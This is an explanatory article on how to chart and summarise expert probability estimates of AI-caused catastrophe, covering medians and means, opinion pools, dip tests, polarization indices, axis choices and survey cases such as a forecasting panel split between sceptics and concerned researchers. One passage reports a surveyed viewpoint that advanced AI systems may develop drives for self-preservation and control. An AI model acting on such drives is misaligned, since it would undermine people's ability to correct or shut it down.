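# Charting Divided Expert Opinion: How to Display Probability Estimates That Spread Widely or Form Camps

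## What a chart of expert probabilities shows

Surveys of expert opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) often include a question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe, by a given date. Answers from AI researchers, trained forecasters and people who work on AI safety range from 0% to near certainty. The headline result of a survey is usually a single figure, most often the median. A chart can show all the answers, provided readers know what it plots.

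Each respondent (a person who answered the question) gives one probability for one event, which will either happen or not. The chart places the possible answers, from 0% to 100%, along one axis and shows how many respondents gave each. This distribution of respondents describes their opinions, not the event itself.

A probability expresses how confident the respondent is. Someone who answers 20% is about as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of five without looking. The same belief can be written as odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 50% is even odds, and 90% is 9 to 1. For rare events, the probability and the odds are nearly equal, since 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. But near certainty, going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one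 percentage point to the probability while multiplying the odds by about ten.

### The example panel

Every chart format discussed below shows the same 20 invented answers, so any difference between two charts comes from the format. The answers, in percent, are 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 90.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The example panel has 20 answers, so its median is 3%, halfway between the two middle answers of 1% and 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here about 15.3%. Nobody on the panel gave the median or the mean as their answer. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the answers lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. The panel's 25% quantile is 0.1% and its 75% quantile is 20%, so even the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200.

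The mean is five times the median because a few high answers make up most of the sum. The respondent at 90% contributes 4.5 of the mean's 15.3 percentage points, and 13 of the 20 people gave an answer below the mean. The effect can be much larger when the scale has no upper limit. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a large survey of AI researchers. One question asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, and the mean was about 784,000 years.

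At the low end the mean has the opposite fault, because it barely changes when a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. Their means are 5.5% and 5.05%, although one forecast is ten times lower in the second pair. The geometric mean of the odds (multiply the odds together, then take the root) gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. This method is more sensitive to small answers, but it can't handle a zero sensibly. In the example panel, one answer of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other 19 people think. Without that person, the result is about 1.7%. A report could therefore summarize this panel as 0%, 1.7%, 3% or 15.3%, and each figure would be correctly calculated.

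Choosing one of these methods doesn't solve the problem either. Two more invented panels of 20 people both have a median of 3%. In the first, four people say 2%, twelve say 3% and four say 4%. In the second, two people give each of ten answers, which start at 0.125% and double each time up to 64%.

| | Agreeing panel | Evenly spread panel | Example panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
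| Mean | 3% | 12.8% | 15.3% |
| Middle half of answers | 3% to 3% | 0.5% to 16% | 0.1% to 20% |
| People strictly between 1% and 10% | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| People at 10% or above | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The median fairly represents everyone's view in the agreeing panel. In the evenly spread panel, it is the centre of a continuous range of views. In the example panel, it falls in a range where only one of the 20 experts gave an answer. Quoting the mean as well would distinguish the agreeing panel from the other two, but would barely distinguish those two from each other.

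The height of a bar on these charts shows how many people gave an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. The most common answer in the example panel is 0.1%, which four people gave, so a chart with one bar for each answer has its tallest bar there. That doesn't give 0.1% a one-in-five chance of being correct, and it hardly makes 0.1% better supported than 20%, which three people gave. In a published survey, a bar at 10% may be tall because ten is a round number, or because the people who chose it had all read the same argument. Inviting more worried people would have raised the bars on the right without changing the risk. Wording can cause the same confusion, as when a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a forecast share of panelists as though it were a probability.

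### Three distributions that look alike

On other charts height does mean likelihood, which causes much of the confusion. A forecaster's full answer to when something will happen is a curve over years, higher where the forecaster thinks the event more likely. This curve is called an outcome distribution, and one person can produce it alone. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought in March 2026, collects several. One is from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median year is 2030, and his 80% interval (which leaves out a 10% chance at each end) runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The width of the curve reflects only his own uncertainty, not disagreement between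 experts.

A 2026 forum discussion shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of distribution. It followed a survey in which 59 people who work on existential risk each named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence. Half of them chose a year from 2031 to 2036. A commenter argued that the survey understated how far views on timing vary, citing two forecasters' curves for the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's curve spanned 168 years between the 10% and 90% quantiles, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland spanned 137. Another commenter replied that these were different kinds of distribution, since each curve showed one person's beliefs while the survey showed many people's medians.

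The reply was correct. If all 59 respondents had held Kokotajlo's curve, each would have reported the same median year, and a chart of the survey would have shown a single spike, even though each person's uncertainty spanned more than 150 years. A narrow spread of answers therefore doesn't show that the respondents are individually confident. The first commenter accepted the correction and then compared the 59 medians with the median years from the 2023 ESPAI. Half of the ESPAI medians fell between around 2045 and some date after 2120, a far wider range than the 59 had given. His broader point still held, but it now rested on a difference between two groups of people.

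In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) defined consensus as the degree of agreement among different people's single-number predictions, and uncertainty as the width of the probability distributions those people hold. They used a survey that collected both from the same forecasters, for inflation and for growth in national product. The spread of the single-number predictions tended to understate the uncertainty the forecasters expressed. A tight cluster of answers therefore doesn't show that forecasters are confident about the outcome.

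The third kind, a pooled outcome distribution, combines the other two by averaging many forecasters' outcome distributions into one curve. In the most common version, the linear opinion pool, the analyst averages the probabilities that the forecasters give for the event happening by each year. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from epidemiology. One model predicts about 100 cases of a disease with a standard deviation of 10, and the other about 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Their linear pool has two peaks, one near each prediction. Averaging the quantiles instead gives a single peak at 110, which is neither model's central prediction.

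The choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging depends on how one interprets the disagreement. According to Howerton and colleagues, the linear pool treats every forecast as a possible future and keeps the differences between forecasts. Quantile averaging treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, so their differences cancel out. Treating the disagreement as noise looks hard to defend when experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

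The variance of a linear pool (the square of its standard deviation) is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. In the disease example the first part is 62.5 and the second is 100, so most of the pool's variance comes from disagreement. The pooled curve alone doesn't reveal this split. Suppose a thousand forecasters all hold the same bell curve centred on 2040, while another thousand are each certain of one particular year, and their chosen years trace out that same curve. The two pools are practically identical, even though the spread comes entirely from individual uncertainty in the first group and entirely from disagreement in the second.

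For a yes-or-no event the loss is complete, because the pool shrinks to one number, the mean of the answers. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends the split to many kinds of forecast, including this one. Take p(1 − p) as the uncertainty in a forecast of p, which is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%. Write m for the mean of the answers. Then

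m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + average of (p − m)²

The first term on the right is the respondents' own uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. For the example panel, the equation gives 0.130 = 0.076 + 0.054, so disagreement accounts for about 41% of the total. Twenty people who all answered 15.3% would produce the same total with no disagreement, so a reader needs the individual answers to tell the two panels apart.

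The curves can also be converted back into a distribution of respondents, with one number per person, by reading off the probability each person's curve gives for the event by a chosen year. Adamczewski did this with curves fitted to the 2023 ESPAI answers. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the median was 20%, and the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60%. Nobody was asked about 2048, so these figures depend on the fitting as well as on the experts' answers. Adamczewski recommends reporting both the uncertainty in the combined forecast and the range of disagreement around it, and he advises against reducing the survey's results to a single year.

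### Why the spread matters for a decision

Someone making a single choice about a single event, with no chance to learn more first, can largely ignore whether the experts' answers spread widely or form camps. They need a probability to make the decision, so the sensible course is to combine the answers into a best estimate and act on that. Two sets of answers that lead to the same estimate should then lead to the same act.

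The average probability is not enough when a risk repeats. Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance that an institution collapses at 1% a year and 39% a year, and one of them is right. The average is 20% a year, which would give the institution about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. But that chance is about 90% if the first expert is right and under 1% if the second is, which averages to about 46%. Averaging the annual forecasts first gives the wrong answer because it ignores the fact that each year of survival is evidence for the first expert. The spread matters for a similar reason when the decision can wait for research. A panel that agrees on 3% leaves little to investigate, whereas a split between 0.1% and 20% suggests that somebody is badly wrong, and finding out who could be very useful.

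Many decisions also depend on whether a quantity will cross a threshold. Howerton and colleagues give the example of a hospital planner who needs the chance that patients will outnumber beds, which a central forecast of patient numbers doesn't supply. Ord makes a similar point about dates in the Forethought essay. On Kokotajlo's curve, transformative AI has a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. By these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

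In a distribution of respondents, by contrast, the shares on either side of the threshold are shares of people. Suppose an agency will pay for a safeguard if the risk is at least 1%. The example panel's median and mean are both well above that. Yet nine of the 20 experts put the risk at 0.5% or lower and would advise against paying, while nine others put it at 10% or higher and might call the safeguard far too small. An official who sees only the median, 3%, will not expect either objection.

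An official who sees the whole spread may be tempted to pick whichever expert suits the budget. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study that drew on expert judgments about river rehabilitation, offers a sounder approach. It notes that large differences may reflect distinct schools of thought, and that it may be best to keep such judgments separate and test how each affects the assessment. The agency would then work through the decision once at 0.1% and once at 20%. If the safeguard is worth buying at both figures, the agency can buy it before the experts resolve their disagreement.

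## Spread, polarization and multiple modes

Working through a decision once at 0.1% and once at 20% makes sense if the experts' estimates cluster around those two figures, but the figures are arbitrary if the estimates are spread evenly across a range. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to distinguish spread, multimodality and polarization, which are easy to confuse.

Spread is how far apart the answers lie, whatever pattern they make. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the rest are. The standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) uses every answer, so a few extreme ones can raise it a lot.

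Both measures work in percentage points or in powers of ten, and the choice can reverse which panel looks more divided. A middle half running from 0.01% to 1% is about one percentage point wide but covers two powers of ten. One running from 30% to 60% is 30 points wide and covers only 0.3 of a power of ten. Because 0 has no logarithm, the standard deviation in powers of ten is undefined for any panel that includes an answer of 0%. The interquartile range can still be calculated as long as fewer than a quarter of the answers are zeros.

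A distribution is multimodal if it has two or more peaks separated by a trough, a range that fewer people chose than the ranges on either side. The peaks may be one or eighty percentage points apart, and some appear on one kind of axis but not on another.

Polarization also requires distance. In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed that a population is more polarized the more its members resemble others in their own group, and the further the groups are from each other. Their index is

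P = K × sum over all pairs of groups i and j of πᵢ^(1+α) × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here πᵢ is the share of people in group i, yᵢ is that group's position, and K is a scaling constant. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and about 1.6, gives extra weight to large groups. If α were 0, the index would measure only spread, as the average distance between two people picked at random.

Suppose 20 people give estimates, five each at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The lower two groups then settle on 15% and the upper two on 35%. The average distance between two people's answers falls from 12.5 points to 10, so the panel is less spread out, but the polarization index (with K and α both set to 1) rises from about 3.1 to 5.

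Three invented panels of 20 people show that spread, polarization and multiple modes don't always occur together. The evenly spread panel is the one from the previous section, with answers from 0.125% to 64%. In the close pair, nine people say 2%, two say 3% and nine say 4%. In the lopsided panel, sixteen say 0.1% and four say 50%.

| | Evenly spread | Close pair | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range, points | 15.5 | 2 | 0 |
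| Interquartile range, powers of ten | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, points | 19.6 | 0.9 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation, powers of ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Two peaks with a trough | No, if ranges are equal in powers of ten | Yes | Yes |
| Tight groups far apart | No | No | Yes |

The evenly spread panel has only spread, and the close pair has two peaks with hardly any spread or distance between them. Polarization always comes with multiple modes, because tight groups that are far apart leave a trough between two peaks. But the interquartile range, the usual summary of spread, can be zero even when a panel is polarized. It is zero for the lopsided panel, although a fifth of the members think the risk is 500 times higher than the others do. The minority's estimates do increase the standard deviation, but it is almost the same as for the evenly spread panel.

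### Testing for more than one peak

With 20 answers, some bunching will happen by chance. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, gave a test for whether a sample departs from a single peak by more than chance would explain. The test uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of answers at or below each value. This curve is steep where answers crowd together and flat where there are few. If the distribution has one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, whereas a second peak makes it steepen again.

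The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve is closest to the panel's, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If half a panel says 0.1% and half says 50%, its cumulative curve jumps to 0.5 at 0.1%, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at 50%. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can jump only at the peak. If it jumps at 0.1%, it must rise smoothly through 50%, where the gap is smallest if it crosses at 0.75, which is 0.25 from both ends of the panel's jump. The dip is therefore 0.25, the largest value possible. When a panel gives only two distinct answers, the dip is half the smaller group's share, so the lopsided panel has a dip of 0.1.

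To judge whether a dip is large, the test compares it with the dips in random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. In large samples, the flat distribution is the single-peaked one hardest to tell from a multimodal distribution. The p-value is the share of those random samples with a dip at least as big as the observed one. A small p-value is evidence against a single peak, but it doesn't show how many peaks there are. R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* describes the alternative as "at least bimodal".

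The dip test is weak on small panels. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* cites a proof that the dip multiplied by the square root of the sample size approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows. Chance dips are therefore larger in small samples, and to be significant, the dip for a panel of 20 must be roughly 2.2 times as large as for a panel of 100. The documentation for his software, *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, includes an example with 100 values, 50 from each of two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. An equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width has two peaks whenever their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so this one does too, but most samples drawn this way do not give a significant result. With only 15 to 30 respondents, the test would be even more likely to miss such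 a division.

Two tight camps of similar size are much easier to detect. Another of Maechler's examples has two answers at 0 and two at 1, and gives a p-value of 0. A panel of 20 split exactly in half between two answers would also easily give a significant result. So a significant result from a small panel may be informative, but a non-significant one is very weak evidence of a single peak.

Even a significant dip test result isn't evidence of polarization, because when people split between two answers, the dip doesn't depend on how far apart those answers are. Ten people at 2% and ten at 4% give the same dip, 0.25, as ten at 0.1% and ten at 50%.

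### A panel recruited from two camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a panel of about this size that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The panel's 22 members were chosen because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people selected for a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

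The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Recruitment for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

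| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 |
| Median at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate hardly changed the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the growing policy response to AI that spring.

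The starting medians differ by a factor of 250, but the individual answers nearly meet, with the highest sceptic answer at 3% and the lowest concerned answer at 4%. Three of the 22 starting answers were below 0.1%, six were between 0.1% and 1%, four were between 1% and 10%, and nine were at 10% or above. The dip between the two peaks is therefore shallow, even though the panel was recruited from two opposed camps. Rosenberg and colleagues caution that members of each group disagreed so much about the short-term questions that the study may have measured many sets of views instead of two.

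The panel can't show that experts in general are split, because the organizers deliberately recruited from both ends. Its overall median also depends on how many people they recruited from each end. The median of all 22 starting answers is 3.5%. It would have been 9.5% with all the concerned participants and any seven of the sceptics, and 1% with all the sceptics and only seven of the concerned participants.

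### Peaks that come from the answering

Rounding can create peaks in a group that has none. If 20 people hold private estimates evenly spaced between 5% and 25%, and each rounds to the nearest 10%, ten people will report 10% and ten will report 20%. The dip test will then give overwhelming evidence of two peaks, because its comparison samples come from a continuous distribution, in which ties don't occur. Rounding can produce peaks like these at popular answers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

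Seven of the eleven concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study began with a multiple of five, and three sceptics began at exactly 0.1%. A tiny answer can reflect a belief only loosely. One sceptic started at 0.2%, although working through a related series of questions had given them a figure about a hundred times lower. Their reasons for the higher figure included a dislike of forecasting 0% and a feeling that they shouldn't use so many significant digits. They then moved to 0.1%, still about 50 times the calculated figure. Software can also round forecasts. Another participant noticed that the project's platform displayed 1.5% as 2%.

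An answer of 50% is particularly hard to interpret. One respondent may have weighed the arguments and concluded that catastrophe is as likely as not. Another may have no idea, and choose the middle of the scale to say so. Both add to the same bar, and a chart can't separate them unless the survey asked a follow-up question. None of the 22 participants in the institute's study gave 50% at either the start or the end, which may be because they had weeks to think and had to explain their forecasts. A quick survey with no "don't know" option doesn't give respondents that time or require an explanation.

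Peaks can also appear when people answer different questions without realizing it. The institute's participants also forecast the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic put this at 1%, ten times the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe. If half of a panel of similar sceptics took "catastrophe" to mean the less severe event, a chart could show one peak near 0.1% and another near 1%, even though everyone held much the same beliefs.

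Careful definitions reduce this problem but don't remove it. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3% after realizing that a collapse that began before 2100 and led to extinction later would count. They then cut it to 0.2% after working out how severe the economic threshold was. Another sceptic mistyped their first answer. The report lists it as 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, but in a note the sceptic described it as one in ten million and said they had meant one in a million. On a logarithmic chart, the correction moves the answer up three powers of ten from the value in the report.

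Pooling estimates from different groups can produce two peaks even when each group's estimates have only one. Those peaks are real features of the sample, but their heights depend on how many people came from each group. A chart that labels everyone an "AI expert" hides the groups, so readers may mistake a difference between professions for a split within each one.

### Two sets of reasons and two peaks

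Some research finds two camps in the reasons people give. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most invitations went to authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the study.

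Field asked respondents how familiar they were with eight technical concepts and when they thought humanity should build artificial general intelligence. Respondents also rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", before and after reading a short article. The articles had little effect on the ratings.

Field concluded that experts cluster around two viewpoints. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, humans can always switch them off, and others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The "controllable tool" group knew less about AI safety concepts and wanted artificial general intelligence sooner.

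The evidence for the two viewpoints is a network in which Field linked beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25. The network shows which beliefs tend to go together, but not that the experts form two groups. The same correlations could appear if experts varied gradually from relaxed to alarmed, with most of them somewhere in the middle.

Field's percentages suggest a good deal of overlap between the viewpoints. Before the reading, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth endorsed one belief from each viewpoint.

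The spread of the ratings also suggests that people did not form camps at the two extremes. The standard deviations for the nine statements ran from 1.03 to 1.32. An even split between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" would give 2, and equal numbers of people choosing each of the five options would give about 1.4. Milder camps at "disagree" and "agree" remain possible, since an even split between those two would give 1.

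Safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals. The sample included few safety researchers, however, so this is weak evidence of a division among experts in general.

Even if the two viewpoints did describe two distinct groups of people, their probabilities might not form two peaks. Field reports no probabilities from his respondents, despite the title of his paper. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the differences between "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, but this doesn't show how many people hold each probability estimate either.

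A probability estimate also depends on the outcome and period in question, so people who reason very differently can give similar estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, the sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned participants gave such arguments more weight. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. A chart of those answers could easily have had a single peak, though the two medians don't prove that it did.

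People can also land in the same camp for opposing reasons. Participants in the study gave the risk of catastrophe they would forecast if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Two members of the concerned group, under the aliases Vincent and Stella, drew opposite conclusions. Vincent took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and put the risk at 60% if it happened and 13.9% if it didn't. Stella thought it would show that people had learned to control AI, and put the risk at 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. Vincent gave such growth a 35% chance and Stella gave it 52%, so their overall risks come to about 30% and 10%. A chart of the main question would place both among the concerned without showing this disagreement about growth.

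## Linear, logarithmic and log-odds axes

The distance between Vincent and Stella on a chart depends on its axis. Their risks of 30% and 10% are 20 percentage points apart, which is a fifth of a linear axis from 0% to 100%. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold change takes the same length, the gap between them is as long as the gap between 0.3% and 0.1%. The choice of axis can also change how many peaks a distribution has, so anyone who reports two camps should say which axis they used.

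### The example panel on three axes

On a 20-centimetre-wide chart of the example panel, a linear axis gives every percentage point 2 millimetres. A log-probability axis instead gives every tenfold change in probability the same length. It can never reach 0%, so here it runs from 0.001% to 100%, with 4 centimetres for each tenfold change.

A log-odds axis treats the odds, p/(1 − p), in the same way. It cannot show 0% or 100%, and here it runs from 0.001% to 99.999%, with 2 centimetres for each tenfold change in the odds. The table gives distances in centimetres from the left end of each axis. It includes 2% and 99% for comparison, although nobody on the panel gave those estimates.

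| Answer | Linear | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 16.0 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 18.0 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

On the linear axis, the 11 answers below 10% merge near the left edge. Ten of them lie within the first 2 millimetres, about the width of one dot. The nonzero answers among the 11 range from 0.001% to 5%, a factor of 5,000, but a reader would see one cluster near zero and nine other answers spread out as far as 90%.

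The log-probability axis separates the low answers. The four people at 0.1% are now 4 centimetres from the pair at 0.01% and 8 centimetres from the pair at 10%. But everything from 10% to 100% has to fit into the last 4 centimetres. Answers of 50% and 99% would be only about 1.2 centimetres apart, the same as 1% and 2%, so a person who gives catastrophe an even chance would appear to agree with one who is nearly sure of it.

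The log-odds axis spreads out both ends of the probability scale. The step from 1% to 2% is still about 0.3 of a power of ten, but the step from 50% to 99% is now two powers of ten. Below 10%, probability and odds are nearly equal, so the two logarithmic axes arrange answers almost identically. Half the log-odds axis lies above 50%, where only one panel member gave an answer, so it wastes space. A chart of this panel could stop at 99% and still show every answer.

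### How the axis changes the shape

Here p is a probability between 0 and 1, and f(p) is the density of answers at p, meaning the share of people per unit of length on the linear axis. Switching to another axis changes the length between two nearby probabilities, but not the share of people whose answers lie between them. If the new axis makes that length ten times greater, the density there falls to a tenth.

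On a log-probability axis the position of an answer is log₁₀ p. A small step dp in probability takes up a length of dp/(p × ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3. Dividing the share of people in that step, f(p) × dp, by this length gives

density on the log₁₀ axis = f(p) × p × ln 10

On a log-odds axis that uses natural logarithms, the position is ln(p/(1 − p)) and the same step takes up dp/(p(1 − p)), so

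density on the log-odds axis = f(p) × p(1 − p)

The factor p lowers the curve near 0%, and the factor p(1 − p) lowers it near both 0% and 100%. Either factor can flatten one peak and create a new one elsewhere.

The Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution shows how much the choice of axis can matter. On a linear axis, its density, 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), is U-shaped, with its lowest point at 50% and steep rises towards 0% and 100%. If experts' answers follow this distribution, about 20% of them are below 10%, another 20% are above 90%, and only 6% are between 45% and 55%. Most readers would see two opposed camps in this curve.

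On the log-probability axis, the density becomes (ln 10/π) × √(p/(1 − p)), which keeps rising up to 100%. About 4% of people fall between 0.1% and 1%, 14% between 1% and 10%, and 80% between 10% and 100%. The camp near zero disappears because the axis spreads its members over infinitely many powers of ten.

On the log-odds axis the density becomes √(p(1 − p))/π, which has a single peak at 50%, where the linear chart has its trough. The range from 10% to 90% contains 59% of the people, and the adjacent ranges of the same length on this axis contain 18% each.

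All three charts correctly show the same people's estimates, so whether there are two peaks depends on the axis as well as on the people. The result of a formal test also depends on the axis. Given a large sample from this distribution, the dip test would find strong evidence against a single peak on the linear axis and none on the other two.

The choice of axis can also create a shape in answers that have no pattern. If people picked numbers at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, the linear chart would be flat. On a log-probability axis, 90% of the answers would crowd into the last power of ten, from 10% to 100%. On a log-odds axis, they would form a hump centred on 50%, which a reader could easily mistake for a shared belief.

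Some divisions appear on every axis. If nobody chose a value in some range, the density there is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by p or p(1 − p) to convert it to a log-probability or log-odds axis. The lopsided panel, with sixteen people at 0.1% and four at 50%, therefore has two groups on all three axes. The answers also keep the same order, so quantiles hardly change. The exception is a median that falls between two answers, because the midpoint depends on the axis. Halfway between 1% and 5% is 3% on a linear axis and 2.2% on a log-probability axis.

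The example panel is less clear-cut, because two people answered in the thin middle range. Grouped by powers of ten, the answers look like two groups: five from 0.1% up to 1%, two from 1% up to 10%, and nine at 10% or above. Grouped by tens of percentage points, they look like one crowd with a long tail: 11 are below 10%, and no other range contains more than three. Anyone who says this panel has two camps is treating ratios between probabilities as the distances that matter.

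### Where to put an answer of 0%

A logarithmic axis cannot show an answer of 0%, and a log-odds axis cannot show 0% or 100%. The designer can drop such answers, draw them at a small floor value, give them a separate bar, or use an axis that is linear near zero.

Dropping the zeros is the easiest solution but the worst, because it always removes the most sceptical people and so makes the panel look more worried than it is. Without its single zero, the example panel's median rises from 3% to 5%.

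A floor value keeps those people on the chart, but at an arbitrary position. With a floor of 0.0001%, the example panel's zero lies one power of ten below the next answer and looks like the natural end of the tail. With a floor of one in a quadrillion, it lies ten powers of ten below, and everybody else's answers fall in the right-hand third of the chart. The one sceptic then looks like an extreme outlier, but only because of the floor the designer chose.

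A high floor creates a cluster instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) plots every answer of 0.1% or less, including 0%, at the bottom of the axis. In the example panel, that rule would put eight people at 0.1%, although only four gave that answer.

Rounding makes the choice of floor matter even more. If ten people believe the risk is 0.4%, ten believe it is 0.6%, and the survey form accepts only whole percentages, ten will enter 0% and ten will enter 1%. A floor of 0.5% would place the two groups a factor of 2 apart on the chart, while a floor of 0.0001% would show two tight camps a factor of 10,000 apart. Their real beliefs differ by a factor of 1.5.

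A separate bar, labelled "0%" and placed to the left of a visible break in the axis, lets readers count the zeros without implying how far they lie from the other estimates. But it also separates someone who typed 0% from someone who typed 0.001%, although the two may hold the same view.

An axis that is linear near zero and logarithmic above can show 0% at its true position. If the linear part runs from 0% to 0.1% and is as long as one power of ten on the logarithmic part, the example panel's answers of 0%, 0.001% and 0.01% all fall within its first tenth. The four people who gave those answers then form a clump beside zero, with another four in a stack at 0.1%. If the linear part ended at 0.001% instead, the clump would spread out. The choice of where the linear part ends is as arbitrary as the choice of a floor, and can create or remove a cluster in much the same way.

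For a published survey, the separate bar seems the safest choice, ideally with a note on how precisely people could answer. If the form accepted only whole percentages, a zero could mean anything below 0.5%.

### Ratios or percentage points

The argument for a logarithmic axis is that people compare rare risks by their ratio. If one danger has a probability of 0.001% and another 1%, the second is a thousand times as likely, and someone deciding which to study first would want to know that, but the linear chart above places the two only 2 millimetres apart.

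Evidence also multiplies odds, which favours the log-odds axis in particular. Suppose a research result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, seeing it should multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by ten. A person at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and a person at 50% to about 91%. These moves cover 0.9 and 41 percentage points, but they are equally long on a log-odds axis.

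The distance between two people on a log-odds axis therefore measures how strong the evidence would have to be to move one to the other's estimate. To move from 0.1% to 20%, the two most common answers in the example panel, someone would need evidence that is about 250 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This assumes that both people interpret the evidence the same way, and Vincent and Stella would interpret it differently.

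A flaw of the log-probability axis is that the spacing between answers depends on whether the survey asks for the chance of a catastrophe or the chance of avoiding one. If the survey had asked for the chance of avoiding one, the example panel's answers would run from 10% to 100%, all within a single power of ten, and the sceptics at 99% and 99.999% would nearly overlap. On a linear or log-odds axis, the new wording would only mirror the chart.

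The case for a linear axis is that expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) depends on differences in percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, raising the probability of extinction from 0.001% to 0.01% adds 720,000 expected deaths, while raising it from 20% to 30% adds 800 million. Yet on the log-probability chart, the smaller increase takes up 4 centimetres and the larger one 0.7.

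That space may also go to differences the respondents hardly meant. A sceptic who can't decide between 0.001% and 0.01% may pick one almost arbitrarily, yet the two are farther apart on the log-probability chart than 20% and 90%.

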